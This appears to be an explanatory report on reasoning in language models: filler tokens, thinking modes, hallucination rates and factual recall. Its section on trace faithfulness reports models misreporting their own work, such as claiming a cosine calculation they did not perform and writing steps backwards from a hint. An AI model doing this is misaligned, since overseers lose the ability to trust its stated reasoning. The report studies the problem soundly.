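Circuit tracing examines a few prompts in detail. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, instead counted how many mathematics problems a model can solve without writing out any steps. The main test used 907 fairly easy competition problems. About 600 came from MATHCOUNTS, an American contest for middle-school students, and most of the rest came from Hungarian high-school contests. One problem is to find the number of ways the police can handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles together in pairs.

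The prompt told the model to reply with a number and nothing else, and gave ten examples of such replies. With Claude models, Greenblatt also began the reply with "Answer:", so the model had to produce the number next. In some versions, meaningless text called filler came between the problem and the answer, such as the numbers from 1 to 300. In others, the prompt contained several copies of the problem. These are the results for Claude Opus 4.5:

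| What came before the answer | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| The problem alone | 45.2% |
| The problem and a promise of filler, but no filler | 45.8% |
| The problem and filler counting to 300 | 51.0% |
| Five copies of the problem | 51.2% |
| The problem and 12,000 thinking tokens | 90.6% |

The 45.2% is hard to explain without some reasoning inside the network. The answers are numbers rather than choices from a list, so guessing would rarely succeed. In the octopus problem, the model has to arrive at 7 × 5 × 3 × 1 = 105, and Opus 4.5 gave the right number after reading five copies of the problem.

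The main alternative explanation is that the model remembered the answers. Greenblatt had earlier found signs of this on older, well-known collections, including the MATH dataset and past problems from the American competitions AMC and AIME. Opus 4.5 solved 80% to 90% of these problems immediately, and its success was unrelated to their difficulty. A model that was working out the answers should do worse on harder problems, so Greenblatt concluded that Opus 4.5 had probably memorized many of the older problems and assembled the 907 problems as a replacement. On the new set, success did fall as difficulty rose. Greenblatt thinks most of the 907 problems were in the training data too, but probably without the answers next to them. Memory may therefore have contributed to the 45.2%, though it is unlikely to account for most of it.

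Opus 4.5 solved 90.6% of the problems with thinking. It missed at least 45 of every 100 problems in one pass but solved them with thinking. The problems were easy by competition standards, so the gap could be wider on problems with longer solutions.

The gain from filler is smaller but more surprising, because filler contains no useful information. The model processes the 300 numbers in parallel with the rest of the prompt, and each added position passes through every layer, so the network has extra places to carry out and store parts of a calculation. He and colleagues describe this as adding width without depth. Filler can help with work that the model can split into parallel parts, but unlike written steps, it can't carry a result from one pass into the next.

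That may be why the benefit levels off. Filler closed only about an eighth of the gap between 45.2% and 90.6%, and counting to 3,000 gave a slightly lower score (50.2%) than counting to 300. The type of filler hardly mattered, with rows of dots giving 50% and dummy Latin text 51%. Greenblatt also tested whether the instructions alone had raised the score by telling the model to expect filler but including none. The score barely changed, so the improvement came from the filler itself.

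Filler does not help every model. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 39% to 46% with filler, while GPT-5.1's stayed at about 20%. On a separate test of pure arithmetic, filler helped Opus 4.5 but cut Gemini 3 Pro's score from 53% to 32%. The competition problems also involve a lot of arithmetic, and Greenblatt could not rule out that filler helps only with the arithmetic. These tests also don't show whether filler helps a model recall a fact.

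Immediate answers improved over successive Claude models. With no filler, Opus 3 solved 19% of the problems, Opus 4 solved 37% and Opus 4.5 solved 45%. Newer models may do better, but some can't run with thinking off.

He and colleagues found a similar gap using a different method. They let open models finish thinking about mathematics problems, replaced the thinking with filler, and made the models answer immediately. Accuracy fell by 52 to 60 percentage points on MATH-500, and Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell by 82 points on the 2024 AIME problems. Without their thinking, the models still solved between 13% and 33% of MATH-500, and the largest did best. He and colleagues attribute these correct answers to what a model can compute in a single pass. But MATH-500 comes from the MATH dataset, which Opus 4.5 appears to have partly memorized, so these models may also have memorized some of the answers.

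### Whether written reasoning shows the real process

A model that writes out a long argument may have reasoned less than it appears to. The written chain of reasoning, often called a trace, is text that the model generates, and it need not describe the computation that produced the answer.

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. But their tracing had found the two parallel routes instead. The model had learned to explain addition from texts written by people, and had separately learned to do addition during training. Similarly, if the user asks how the chatbot found the chemist's university, it may reply that it first identified the adviser, but that reply would not be evidence that it had done so.

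The steps a model writes before its answer can also be misleading. When Claude had to find the square root of 0.64 as part of a problem, Anthropic researchers found that features for the square root of 64 were active inside the network, consistent with what it wrote. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done the calculation, but the researchers found no sign that it had. If they gave it a hint about the answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards from the hint and wrote steps that would lead to the suggested answer.

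Other researchers have found the same problem without tracing circuits. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Yanda Chen and others, is one of two papers that He and colleagues cite for the finding that reasoning traces often leave out the true reasons for an answer.

Quanta Magazine describes several experiments that suggest models don't need much of the text in their reasoning traces. Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University replaced correct traces with incorrect or irrelevant ones, and performance on a formal reasoning task did not decline. The group also found that a model trained only on correct traces sometimes wrote an invalid trace and still reached the right solution. Researchers at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, found that 30% to 60% of the thinking steps in leading open models had minimal effect on the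 answers to mathematics questions.

Many individual steps can be redundant even if the model needs the trace as a whole, so this doesn't necessarily conflict with the large losses that He and colleagues saw when they erased the thinking. When they kept only the first quarter of Qwen3-32B's thinking on the 2024 AIME problems, accuracy was 13%, rising to 33% with half and 60% with three quarters. Accuracy closely followed how often the part they kept already contained the answer. Shuffling the sentences of a finished trace changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points, because the model could still find the sentence that stated the result. Shuffling the individual tokens lowered accuracy as much as erasing the trace.

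The results for incorrect traces can also be reconciled with the proofs, though less easily. A trace can be wrong as an argument and still contain information that later passes can use. The proofs require the trace to carry intermediate results forward when a problem has a long chain of dependent steps, but people don't have to be able to read those results or agree with the steps. William Merrill, who worked with Sabharwal on the proof about one-way streets, told Quanta Magazine that nothing guarantees a trace will be meaningful. For a problem with few dependent steps, the model may not need the trace.

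Researchers still disagree about what traces represent in the most capable models. Kambhampati suspects that a model mostly retrieves something close to an answer from its training, and that thinking tokens make the right retrieval more likely, much as mumbling can jog a person's memory. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the company's model reasons as a human would, and pointed to the chain of thought OpenAI had published for the model's proof about the unit distance problem in geometry. The published text was a summary, which two human experts had rewritten with the help of another model. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish the raw traces of their reasoning models, so outside researchers have done much of their work on traces with smaller open models. Those results may not hold for the largest models.

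## The same model with thinking off and on

Written reasoning can improve a model's answer even when it misdescribes how the model reached that answer. The third step of the folk claim is that a model makes more errors on complex questions when it does no reasoning, which depends on how large that improvement is.

Developers often publish error rates for fast and slow chatbots, but many of these figures compare different models. For its GPT-5 generation, OpenAI measured the share of incorrect factual claims in answers to real ChatGPT conversations, with web browsing switched on. Its chart, *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, reports 4.5% for gpt-5-thinking, 9.6% for its fast counterpart, gpt-5-main, and 12.7% for o3, an older OpenAI model that also thinks before it answers. Thinking appears to halve the error rate when gpt-5-main is compared with gpt-5-thinking,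 but to raise it when gpt-5-main is compared with o3. As with DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, differences in training may explain part of the gap between models.

Two models can differ even when they share a version number. OpenAI's system card *GPT-5.5 Instant* treats that fast model as distinct from GPT-5.5, which the card calls GPT-5.5 Thinking to avoid confusion.

Running one model in both modes removes most of these differences. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the switch works in the open Qwen3 models. With thinking on, the model writes its working in a marked block and then answers. With thinking off, the software inserts an empty block after the question and the model continues from there. Both modes use the same weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned.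 If the model gets a question wrong with thinking off and reliably right with thinking on, a lack of knowledge can't explain the error. The switch may still change more than the amount of working, because training can make a model more cautious in one mode than in the other.

### Single facts

In an appendix to their study of longer thinking, Zhao and colleagues compared six models with thinking off and on. They used 800 questions from SimpleQA, each about a single fact, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. They also used all 824 questions in FRAMES, many of which are multi-hop, meaning they require combining two or more facts. One is which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Pablo Picasso died. The models had no search tool.

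Another language model marked each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The researchers checked 300 of its marks by hand and disagreed with two. The thinking was short, averaging between about 190 and 1,000 tokens depending on the model and the test.

These are the SimpleQA results with thinking off and then on. The last column, the error rate when answering, is calculated from the published figures.

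| SimpleQA | Correct | Wrong, out of all questions | Wrong, out of questions attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1% → 41.4% | 24.5% → 14.9% | 55% → 26% |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0% → 22.1% | 82.4% → 40.6% | 85% → 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% → 22.4% | 29.1% → 48.1% | 70% → 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% → 25.9% | 37.5% → 46.3% | 62% → 64% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8% → 3.3% | 77.1% → 30.0% | 95% → 90% |
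| Qwen3-14B | 4.0% → 3.4% | 48.6% → 33.1% | 92% → 91% |

GPT-5's results fit well with the common belief that immediate answers are more likely to be hallucinated. The model was told to answer only when it was sure, but with thinking off, more than half of the answers it gave were false. With thinking on, it used an average of 477 thinking tokens and answered twice as many questions correctly, and about a quarter of the answers it gave were false.

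The other results are harder to interpret, because thinking also changed how often the models answered. With thinking on, Qwen3-8B abstained on 67% of the questions instead of 19%. The share of questions it got wrong fell by 47 points, but the share it got right also fell slightly, and when it did answer, it was still wrong nine times out of ten.

Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the opposite pattern, abstaining on 58% of the questions with thinking off and 30% with thinking on. Per thousand questions, thinking led to 98 more correct answers and 190 more wrong ones, so it caused more hallucinations as a share of all questions. But the share of the model's answers that were wrong barely changed, from 70% to 68%, and with 800 questions that difference could easily be chance. A user who got an answer from Gemini therefore had about as much reason to doubt it in either mode.

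GPT-5 mini shows both effects. Its share of wrong answers fell by 42 points, while correct answers rose by about 7 points and abstentions by about 35, although its prompt didn't mention abstaining.

With thinking on, only the two GPT-5 models became much more reliable on the single-fact questions they answered. The error rates of the other four models changed by five points or less.

### Questions that combine facts

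The FRAMES questions are closer to what people mean by a complex question. Like the question about the chemist's adviser, the one about Pink Floyd requires the model to find one fact (Picasso died in 1973) before it can look for the other (*The Dark Side of the Moon*).

| FRAMES | Correct | Wrong, out of all questions | Wrong, out of questions attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 14.6% → 64.9% | 10.4% → 15.4% | 42% → 19% |
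| GPT-5 mini | 22.0% → 47.1% | 61.9% → 30.8% | 74% → 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.9% → 32.8% | 25.1% → 25.9% | 60% → 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50.4% → 52.8% | 42.0% → 37.1% | 45% → 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.3% → 17.0% | 64.3% → 37.4% | 89% → 69% |
| Qwen3-14B | 8.6% → 18.3% | 37.0% → 34.1% | 81% → 65% |

The evidence supports the folk claim much better here. Every model answered more questions correctly with thinking on, and five of the six at least roughly doubled their share of correct answers. The error rate when answering fell for all six, by 16 to 34 points for every model except Claude Sonnet 4, whose four-point drop could be chance. Both Qwen3 models, which had gained nothing on single facts, got about twice as many of these questions right. Zhao and colleagues suggest that thinking helps when a model already holds useful information but doesn't fully use it in an immediate answer.

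GPT-5 still answered a larger share of questions wrongly with thinking on, 15.4% compared with 10.4%. It abstained on 75% of the questions with thinking off, which left it fewer chances to be wrong, but on only 20% with thinking on. When it did answer, its error rate fell from 42% to 19%, so any given answer was much more likely to be true, even though it would give about 50 more false answers per thousand questions.

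The two error rates cover different questions, because the model chooses which ones to attempt. This probably makes thinking look less helpful than it is for GPT-5. With thinking off, the model attempted only a quarter of FRAMES, presumably the questions it was most confident about, and still got 42% of them wrong. With thinking on, it attempted more than three times as many, and its error rate was less than half as high.

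Whether thinking is worth the extra wrong answers depends on how many extra correct ones come with them. Thinking added ten correct answers for each wrong one for GPT-5 on FRAMES, but only one for every two wrong ones for Gemini on SimpleQA. Kalai and colleagues propose a scoring rule that deducts more for a wrong answer as the required confidence rises. Under that rule, GPT-5 scores better on FRAMES with thinking on unless the user requires more than about 91% confidence. Gemini scores better on SimpleQA with thinking on only if the user requires less than about 34% confidence, which few people asking a factual question would accept.

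### How clean the comparison is

The weights stay the same within each row of the two tables, but some other conditions vary.

The main problem is that the models didn't all get the same prompt. Zhao and colleagues told most models to answer only when sure and otherwise to say "I don't know". With that instruction, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 abstained on more than 80% of the questions, so the researchers removed it for those two. This inflates their shares of wrong answers compared with the other models, so the rows aren't a fair ranking.

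For Claude Sonnet 4, the prompt also changed between the two modes. With thinking off, it was just a request for an answer, while the thinking prompt included the rough number of thinking tokens available and an instruction to use all of them. Claude's small gains therefore reflect the change in instructions as well as turning thinking on, and a model told to keep thinking may behave differently from one that can stop on its own.

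The prompts also let the model reason outside the thinking block. They asked for the answer on a separate line after the word "Answer:", so a model with thinking off could work through the question above that line. Such visible reasoning might explain why Claude got half of FRAMES right with thinking off, more than three times GPT-5's share, and gained so little from thinking. This is only a guess, and Claude may also have known more of the facts or been better at combining them within a pass.

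Thinking could not be turned off completely in GPT-5, so the researchers used its "minimal" effort level as "off", at which it averaged zero thinking tokens. For the commercial models, "on" was a low setting. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a budget of only 256 thinking tokens, which often cut its reasoning short, and its accuracy on SimpleQA rose by more than six points when the budget was raised to 1,024. Its row therefore understates how many more questions it could answer with thinking on.

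None of these problems is likely to explain the main result. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini each improved on both tests by far more than chance would produce, and there is no sign that the prompts favored one mode for these two models. The evidence is weakest for Claude Sonnet 4.

### Answers corrected and answers spoiled

Average accuracy doesn't show how thinking affected individual questions. If thinking raises accuracy from 52% to 56%, it may have corrected a few wrong answers and left the rest unchanged, or it may have corrected many and made nearly as many right answers wrong.

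Wang and colleagues at the University of Maryland ran Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, once with thinking off and once with thinking on. The model was right both times on 44.68% of the questions and wrong both times on 36.08%. With thinking on, a wrong answer became right on 11.74% of all questions, and a right answer became wrong on 7.50%. Accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4%, but about one in seven of the answers that had been right without thinking became wrong with it.

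The other four Qwen3 models tested range from 1.7 billion to 32 billion weights, and all showed the same pattern. Thinking changed 10.2% to 12.3% of answers from wrong to right and 5.4% to 6.8% from right to wrong. The smallest model had the largest net gain, 6.9 points, while the two largest models each gained about 4 points.

Wang and colleagues use "thinking-induced hallucination" for answers that went from correct to incorrect with thinking on, but some of the 7.50% may be abstentions rather than false answers. Their comparison sorts answers only into correct and incorrect, so it would also count cases where the model gave the right answer immediately but said "I don't know" after thinking.

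Thinking may not have caused all of the changes in the answers, because a language model usually picks each token partly at random and can answer the same question differently on two runs in the same mode. Suppose that a model has probability *p* of answering a certain question correctly, with or without thinking. The chance that the first run is right and the second wrong is then *p*(1 − *p*), and the chance of the reverse is the same. If Qwen3-8B had a 50% chance of being right on 30% of the questions and always gave the same result on the rest, then between two runs in the same mode, an average of 7.5% of the answers would change from right to wrong and another 7.5% from wrong to right.

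Random variation could therefore explain every spoiled answer and an equal number of the corrected ones. It can't easily explain the difference between 11.74% and 7.50%, because random changes should roughly cancel out over a large set of questions. The net gain of 4.2 points is better evidence about thinking than either percentage alone.

The main comparison uses one answer per question in each mode, so it doesn't show how many answers would have changed between two runs in the same mode. A better test would collect many answers to each question in both modes and look for questions that the model usually gets right without thinking but usually gets wrong with it. This would also match the paper's theory, which defines the value of thinking on a question as the difference between the model's average scores in the two modes.

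Other results confirm that a model's answers can change a good deal even when the thinking setting does not. Zhao and colleagues compared single answers with the majority vote of 15 answers from the same model at the same setting. For Gemini 2.5 Flash on SimpleQA, when the single answer was wrong and the vote was not, the vote was correct in 44% of cases and an abstention in the rest. A vote differs from a second run because it favors the model's most frequent answer. But if the vote can be correct when a single answer is wrong, we must expect some of the flips on TriviaQA to occur by chance.

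Wang and colleagues have some evidence that thinking itself causes errors. When an answer went from right to wrong with thinking on, the thinking text often contained phrases such as "Hmm, not sure" and "but I'm getting confused". They infer that the model could produce the correct fact but abandoned it while thinking, which is plausible for some questions. To show that the doubts caused the errors, they would also need to know how often the same phrases appear when thinking leaves a right answer unchanged or corrects a wrong one.

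To reduce the damage, the researchers propose a training method called MARGO. The model answers each question several times with thinking and several times without, and MARGO scores each answer relative to the whole group. Thinking therefore scores lower on questions where answering directly works better. The researchers report that this training made Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B more accurate across six sets of factual questions without making them worse at mathematics.

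Whatever caused each change, thinking corrected more answers than it spoiled at every size of Qwen3. Users can't tell in advance which answers it will spoil, so leaving it on was the better policy for these trivia questions. The advantage was fairly small, and much smaller than on FRAMES.

### Newer models

Most of the models in these experiments date from 2025. Direct factual tests of the newest models in both modes are scarce.

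Artificial Analysis, the testing company behind AA-Omniscience, combines ten tests into an overall "Intelligence Index". OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 45 with thinking off, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Non-reasoning)*. At maximum effort it scored 53 on what appears to be the same version of the index (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Thinking clearly helped, but most of the ten tests involve office work, coding or science. Only AA-Omniscience is devoted to whether a model recalls facts and declines to answer when it doesn't know them. The eight-point gap therefore doesn't measure how many false statements thinking prevents.

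A later version of the index has results for the same model at five effort levels. In Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*, the score rises from 43 at low effort to 52 at medium, 55 at high and extra high, and 57 at maximum. The answer began after about 3 seconds at low effort, 6 at medium and 200 at maximum. Going from low to medium effort therefore added nine points and about three seconds of waiting, while going from medium to maximum added five points and about three minutes. If factual questions follow the same pattern, going from very little thinking to some helps more than any further increase.

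AA-Omniscience gives a closer look at factual questions, but the published highlights cover only the upper effort levels. Its net score is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly. The wrong share in this table is therefore the percentage correct minus the net score, and may be off by a point because of rounding. The figures for Claude Fable 5.2 come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the version current in December 2026. Those for Claude Opus 5 come from the August results for the original test by Jackson and colleagues.

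| Model and effort level | Correct | Net score | Wrong, out of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum | 79% | 67 | 12% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, extra high | 78% | 65 | 13% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, high | 77% | 64 | 13% |
| Claude Opus 5, maximum | 61% | 37 | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5, extra high | 60% | 35 | 25% |

The two models' scores aren't comparable, because version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Some of Fable 5.2's answers may also have come from a fallback model, since its safety filters can pass requests to one. Within each model, raising effort by one step added about one point of accuracy and hardly changed the share of wrong answers.

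The differences between high and extra high effort are equally small for other models. In the April results from Jackson and colleagues, GPT-5.5 answered 56% of questions correctly at high effort and 57% at extra high. In September, GPT-6 Astra had a net score of 44 at high effort and 43 at extra high. These results are weak evidence about immediate answers, because even "high" involves a lot of thinking, but they suggest that users gain little from raising the effort further when a model is already thinking hard about a factual question.

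Changing the model makes a much larger difference. Artificial Analysis compared GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, both at maximum effort. The hallucination rate, which leaves out correctly answered questions, fell from 92% to 51%, while accuracy rose by four points. When it didn't have the right answer, GPT-5.6 Sol guessed almost every time even at maximum effort, while GPT-6 Astra abstained about half the time.

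Thinking also does not always make a new model more cautious. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Claude Mythos 5 on AA-Omniscience. It gave more correct answers and more wrong ones, so its net score was about the same.

Two Gemini 4 models, Carbon at medium effort and Argon at high effort, had the lowest hallucination rates in December, at 4% each. The share of all questions that a model answers wrong can't exceed its hallucination rate, so each model answered at most about 4% of the questions wrong. Because these are different models at different settings, we can't tell from the figures how the effort setting affected either rate.

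The lowest hallucination rate in September was 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that Jackson and colleagues tested in its non-reasoning mode. The low rate doesn't mean the model knows much, since a model that abstained on every question would score 0%. But it does show that a model can be trained to decline nearly every question it can't answer, even when it responds immediately.

OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT's fast models support the same conclusion. *ChatGPT* (Nicolas, 2026), a German news article, reports OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5 Instant made about half as many false claims on medicine, law and finance as its predecessor, GPT-5.3 Instant. In August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol and a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna, replaced GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) compares the three models on three sets of difficult prompts: conversations with many factual claims, conversations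 that users had flagged for errors, and medical, legal and financial questions. A grading model with web access checked the answers. Sol's factual error rates were roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on all three sets. Luna's were more than 60% lower on the medical, legal and financial questions and about 30% lower on the other two sets.

These comparisons are between different models, so they can't measure the effect of thinking. They also show relative reductions on prompts that OpenAI chose because its models tend to fail on them, not the error rate in everyday use. OpenAI states that it runs its safety evaluations at the lowest reasoning settings available to users, because most ChatGPT use happens there. If it ran the factuality tests the same way, a large share of the errors in GPT-5.5 Instant's fast answers came from the model itself, and OpenAI removed them without making users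 wait for long reasoning.

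## How thinking helps a model recall facts

Turning thinking on doubled the share of single-fact questions that GPT-5 answered correctly. This is puzzling because thinking gives the model no new information. In arithmetic, the model can use the result of each written step in the next. But it can't work out the name of the person who won an award in 2010 this way, and has to have learned it in training.

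Thinking also helps some models other than GPT-5 recall facts. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026) compared how three open models answered normally and with an empty thinking block. On TriviaQA, GPT-OSS-20B got 45.2% right without thinking and 60.1% with it, and Olmo-3-7B-Think went from 41.4% to 55.1%. The third model, which was much smaller, gained less than one point. These models normally think before they answer, so the empty block may itself lower their accuracy and exaggerate the gain. Even so, the two larger models probably held many answers that they could not produce immediately.

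### Stored facts and recallable facts

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*. A model may get a fact wrong because it never stored the fact (an empty shelf) or because it stored the fact but cannot retrieve it (a lost key). The researchers took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and collected more than 4 million answers from 13 Google and OpenAI models.

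Each fact connects two things, such as the Scottish band Love and Money and its bassist, Bobby Paterson. To test whether a model had stored the fact, the researchers gave it the start of the Wikipedia article, cut off just before Paterson's name, and asked it to continue. In a second version, the passage ended with a question about the bassist. The model answered each version eight times with thinking off. The researchers counted the fact as stored if more than half the answers to either version were right.

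To test recall, models were asked four short questions without the passage. Two asked for the bassist and two for the band, each in different words. A model counted as knowing the fact only if it answered each question correctly more than half the time.

The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. They could not recall 25% to 33% of them with thinking off, and about 11% to 12% even with thinking on. In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that a model had stored but could not recall directly, compared with less than 20% of the facts it had not stored. This suggests that thinking mainly helps a model recall facts it has already stored.

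The gap between storage and recall comes partly from how the two are defined. One success is enough for a fact to count as stored, but the model must answer all four questions correctly to count as knowing it. A model that can name the bassist but not the band has a recall failure. Some of the gap remains even when the test is easier. GPT-5 knew 82.9% of its stored facts when the questions ran in the same direction as the article.

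Larger models store more facts but still fail to recall many of them. In Google's open Gemma 3 family, the smallest model had failed to store 85% of the facts, and the largest 23%. From the smallest model to the largest, the share of facts that were stored but not recalled grew to a third with thinking on and 40% with thinking off.

Recall fails most often for rare facts and for questions that reverse the order in which the source states a fact. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most visited fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the least visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones. With thinking off, it recalled 84.6% of the popular facts it had stored and 63.3% of the rare ones. Thinking raised recall by 11 percentage points for popular facts and 20 for rare ones.

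Reversed questions followed the same pattern. GPT-5 recalled 74% of its stored facts when the question started from the end of the sentence, such as naming the bassist and asking for the band. Thinking added 19 points there, compared with 12 in the original direction, and nearly closed the gap. The models had little trouble recognizing the right band when reversed questions were multiple-choice, so they had stored the connection and only had difficulty producing the answer themselves.

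Calderon and colleagues used the eight answers to each question to test whether thinking helps only by making answers more varied, which would give a model more chances to hit on the right one. Greater variety would increase the number of questions with at least one right answer, but not the number a model answers correctly nearly every time. In the models trained to think, thinking increased both. Most of the Gemma 3 models, which the researchers only prompted to reason step by step, more often had at least one right answer but were right less consistently, so the benefit may depend on training a model to think. The researchers cannot fully rule out that the models worked out some answers from other facts, although none of the questions required it.

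These recall failures are mostly hallucinations. The prompts asked for a short answer and the models rarely declined to give one, so when GPT-5 could not recall a fact it had stored, it usually stated something false. Fewer than 5% of the responses were partly right, unattempted or impossible to check.

The profiles slightly overstate the benefit of thinking because they count the facts that a model recovers by thinking but don't subtract those it recalled immediately and failed to recall after thinking. Wikipedia is also a favorable source because developers train models on it heavily. A model that has stored 95% of these facts may have stored a much smaller share of the facts about a little-known chemist with no article.

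### Extra computation without content

In *Thinking to Recall* (2026), Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues investigated how thinking helps a model recall a stored fact. They used 1,000 questions from *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, which asks in fixed wording who wrote a given book or whom a given person married. Two of the researchers also worked on the Wikipedia study.

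They first tested whether the content of the thinking matters. They let Gemini 2.5 Flash think about each question, then replaced its thinking with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length, and had it answer again. The last row of this table covers slightly fewer questions than the others (975 and 961).

| Gemini 2.5 Flash, correct answers | SimpleQA Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
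| Thinking off | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| "Let me think." repeated | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| The model's own thinking | 27.9% | 56.9% |

A user who receives one answer would therefore get most of the benefit of thinking from meaningless filler. As in the mathematics problems, filler lets the network do more computation before it answers.

To check whether thinking mode alone explained the improvement, the researchers put "Let me think." in the thinking block only once. The model did consistently worse than with the full-length filler, so the length made a difference. On SimpleQA Verified, the gains rose until the filler reached about 2,048 tokens, then declined at 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384.

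In one of the paper's examples, the question was which year the National Inventors Hall of Fame inducted Mary Engle Pennington. With thinking off, the model answered 2019. With thinking on, it gave the correct year, 2018, although its thinking only restated the question and planned a web search that it could not run. It also answered 2018 with the full-length filler, but gave a wrong answer with the single sentence. Answers vary from run to run, so one case proves little, but this one illustrates the pattern in the averages.

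Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, found a similar effect in a different model. They asked DeepSeek V3 questions such as what 93 plus Mozart's age at death is. Its accuracy rose from 54% to about 72% when 100 to 500 dots, numbers or letters came between the question and the answer. Scrambled sequences helped less, and on these tasks filler placed before the question did not help.

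When they copied the network's internal state at the filler positions from one question to another with the same number to add, the model gave the first question's answer 13% of the time. So the state at those positions held information that affected the answer. But this is only limited evidence about recall, because the task combines a fact with a sum. In a version with two facts, when the model answered incorrectly, it had usually retrieved both facts but failed to add them. Some of the benefit of filler may come from easier arithmetic. The questions used by Gekhman and colleagues require no arithmetic, so their result is better evidence that computation alone can help with recall.

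### Related facts as reminders

Filler did not match real thinking on every measure. Gekhman and colleagues had the model answer each question 100 times and calculated pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* answers is right. If a model has a 1% chance of answering correctly on each try, its pass@1 is 1%, but its pass@100 is 63%. With a large *k*, the measure shows whether a model can produce the right answer at all, even if a user would almost never see it. No amount of filler raised pass@*k* as much as real thinking did, so the content of the thinking must contribute something.

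The researchers found that when the model thought about a single fact, it mostly listed candidate answers, described searches it would run, and mentioned related facts, rather than building an argument. They suspected that the related facts helped the model recall the answer, an effect they called factual priming. Similarly, in people, thinking about one concept makes related ones easier to remember.

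To test whether the facts a model recalls while thinking help it answer, researchers used another model to extract the facts from each thinking text. They removed facts that only repeated the question, and statements that identified the correct answer or the answer the model had given. Then they turned thinking off and added the remaining facts to the question. The model did considerably better than with meaningless text of the same length. It did better still when the facts replaced its thinking, and on EntityQuestions this matched the results of full thinking with far fewer tokens.

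The researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash who the tenth king of Nepal was. With thinking off, it wrongly named Jitari Malla. With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and correctly named the tenth, Birendra. The researchers then removed the statement that Birendra was the tenth king and gave the model the rest of the list with thinking off, and it answered Birendra. When they replaced the list with meaningless text of the same length, it named the seventh king.

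The list doesn't include the tenth king, so the model must have supplied that name from memory. Besides helping the model recall the name, the list rules out nine wrong answers and shows how far the sequence has reached, so the example falls somewhere between recall and reasoning. The model can also count through a list in writing but may struggle to do so in one pass.

The method could also leak answers, because the researchers kept mentions of the correct answer that weren't linked to the question. When they removed every mention, the facts helped less, but still considerably more than filler.

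In *From Storage to Access*, Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026) found further support. They trained a model to write down facts that might help with a question, then gave those facts to a copy without this training, which answered the question. Both copies also saw a few retrieved facts that did not include the answer. On HotpotQA, where questions combine facts from different articles, this raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B from 36.2% to 42.3%. According to a model that judged the written facts, more than half contained knowledge that direct questions had failed to bring out. This is a less clean test of reminders, because the training rewarded any facts that led to the right answer, which could include facts that stated it.

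Training can also improve recall without visibly improving the reasoning. Ma and Hewitt rewarded GPT-OSS-20B for correct answers on TriviaQA, and its accuracy with thinking rose from 60.1% to 70.0%, while its thinking grew only from 94 to 107 tokens on average. They read the thinking and found no consistent improvement in the reasoning, and in many cases the trained model mentioned the right answer sooner. Thinking can therefore help a model recall a fact without resembling a chain of deductions. This fits Kambhampati's comparison of thinking tokens to mumbling that jogs a person's memory, at least for questions of this kind.

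### When the reminders are false

Some of the reminders a model writes while thinking are wrong. In one example, Wang and colleagues asked a model which country administers Christmas Island. It correctly answered Australia with thinking off, but with thinking on it confused the island with British territories and answered the United Kingdom.

Gekhman and colleagues looked for this problem in all 100 thinking texts that Gemini 2.5 Flash had generated for each of their questions. A copy of the model with web search separately checked each fact extracted from the texts. The researchers agreed with all 20 of the verdicts they checked by hand. They discarded texts with no facts or with facts that the model couldn't verify, and divided the rest into those with only true facts and those with at least one false fact.

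| Correct final answers | Only true facts in the thinking | At least one false fact |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified | 41.4% | 26.4% |
| EntityQuestions | 71.1% | 32.2% |

On EntityQuestions, accuracy is less than half as high when the thinking contains a false fact, but the false fact may not cause the whole drop. Hard questions probably produce both more false facts and more wrong answers. If a model knows little about an obscure novelist, it may get the novelist's birthplace wrong while thinking and the title of the novel wrong in the answer, without the first mistake causing the second.

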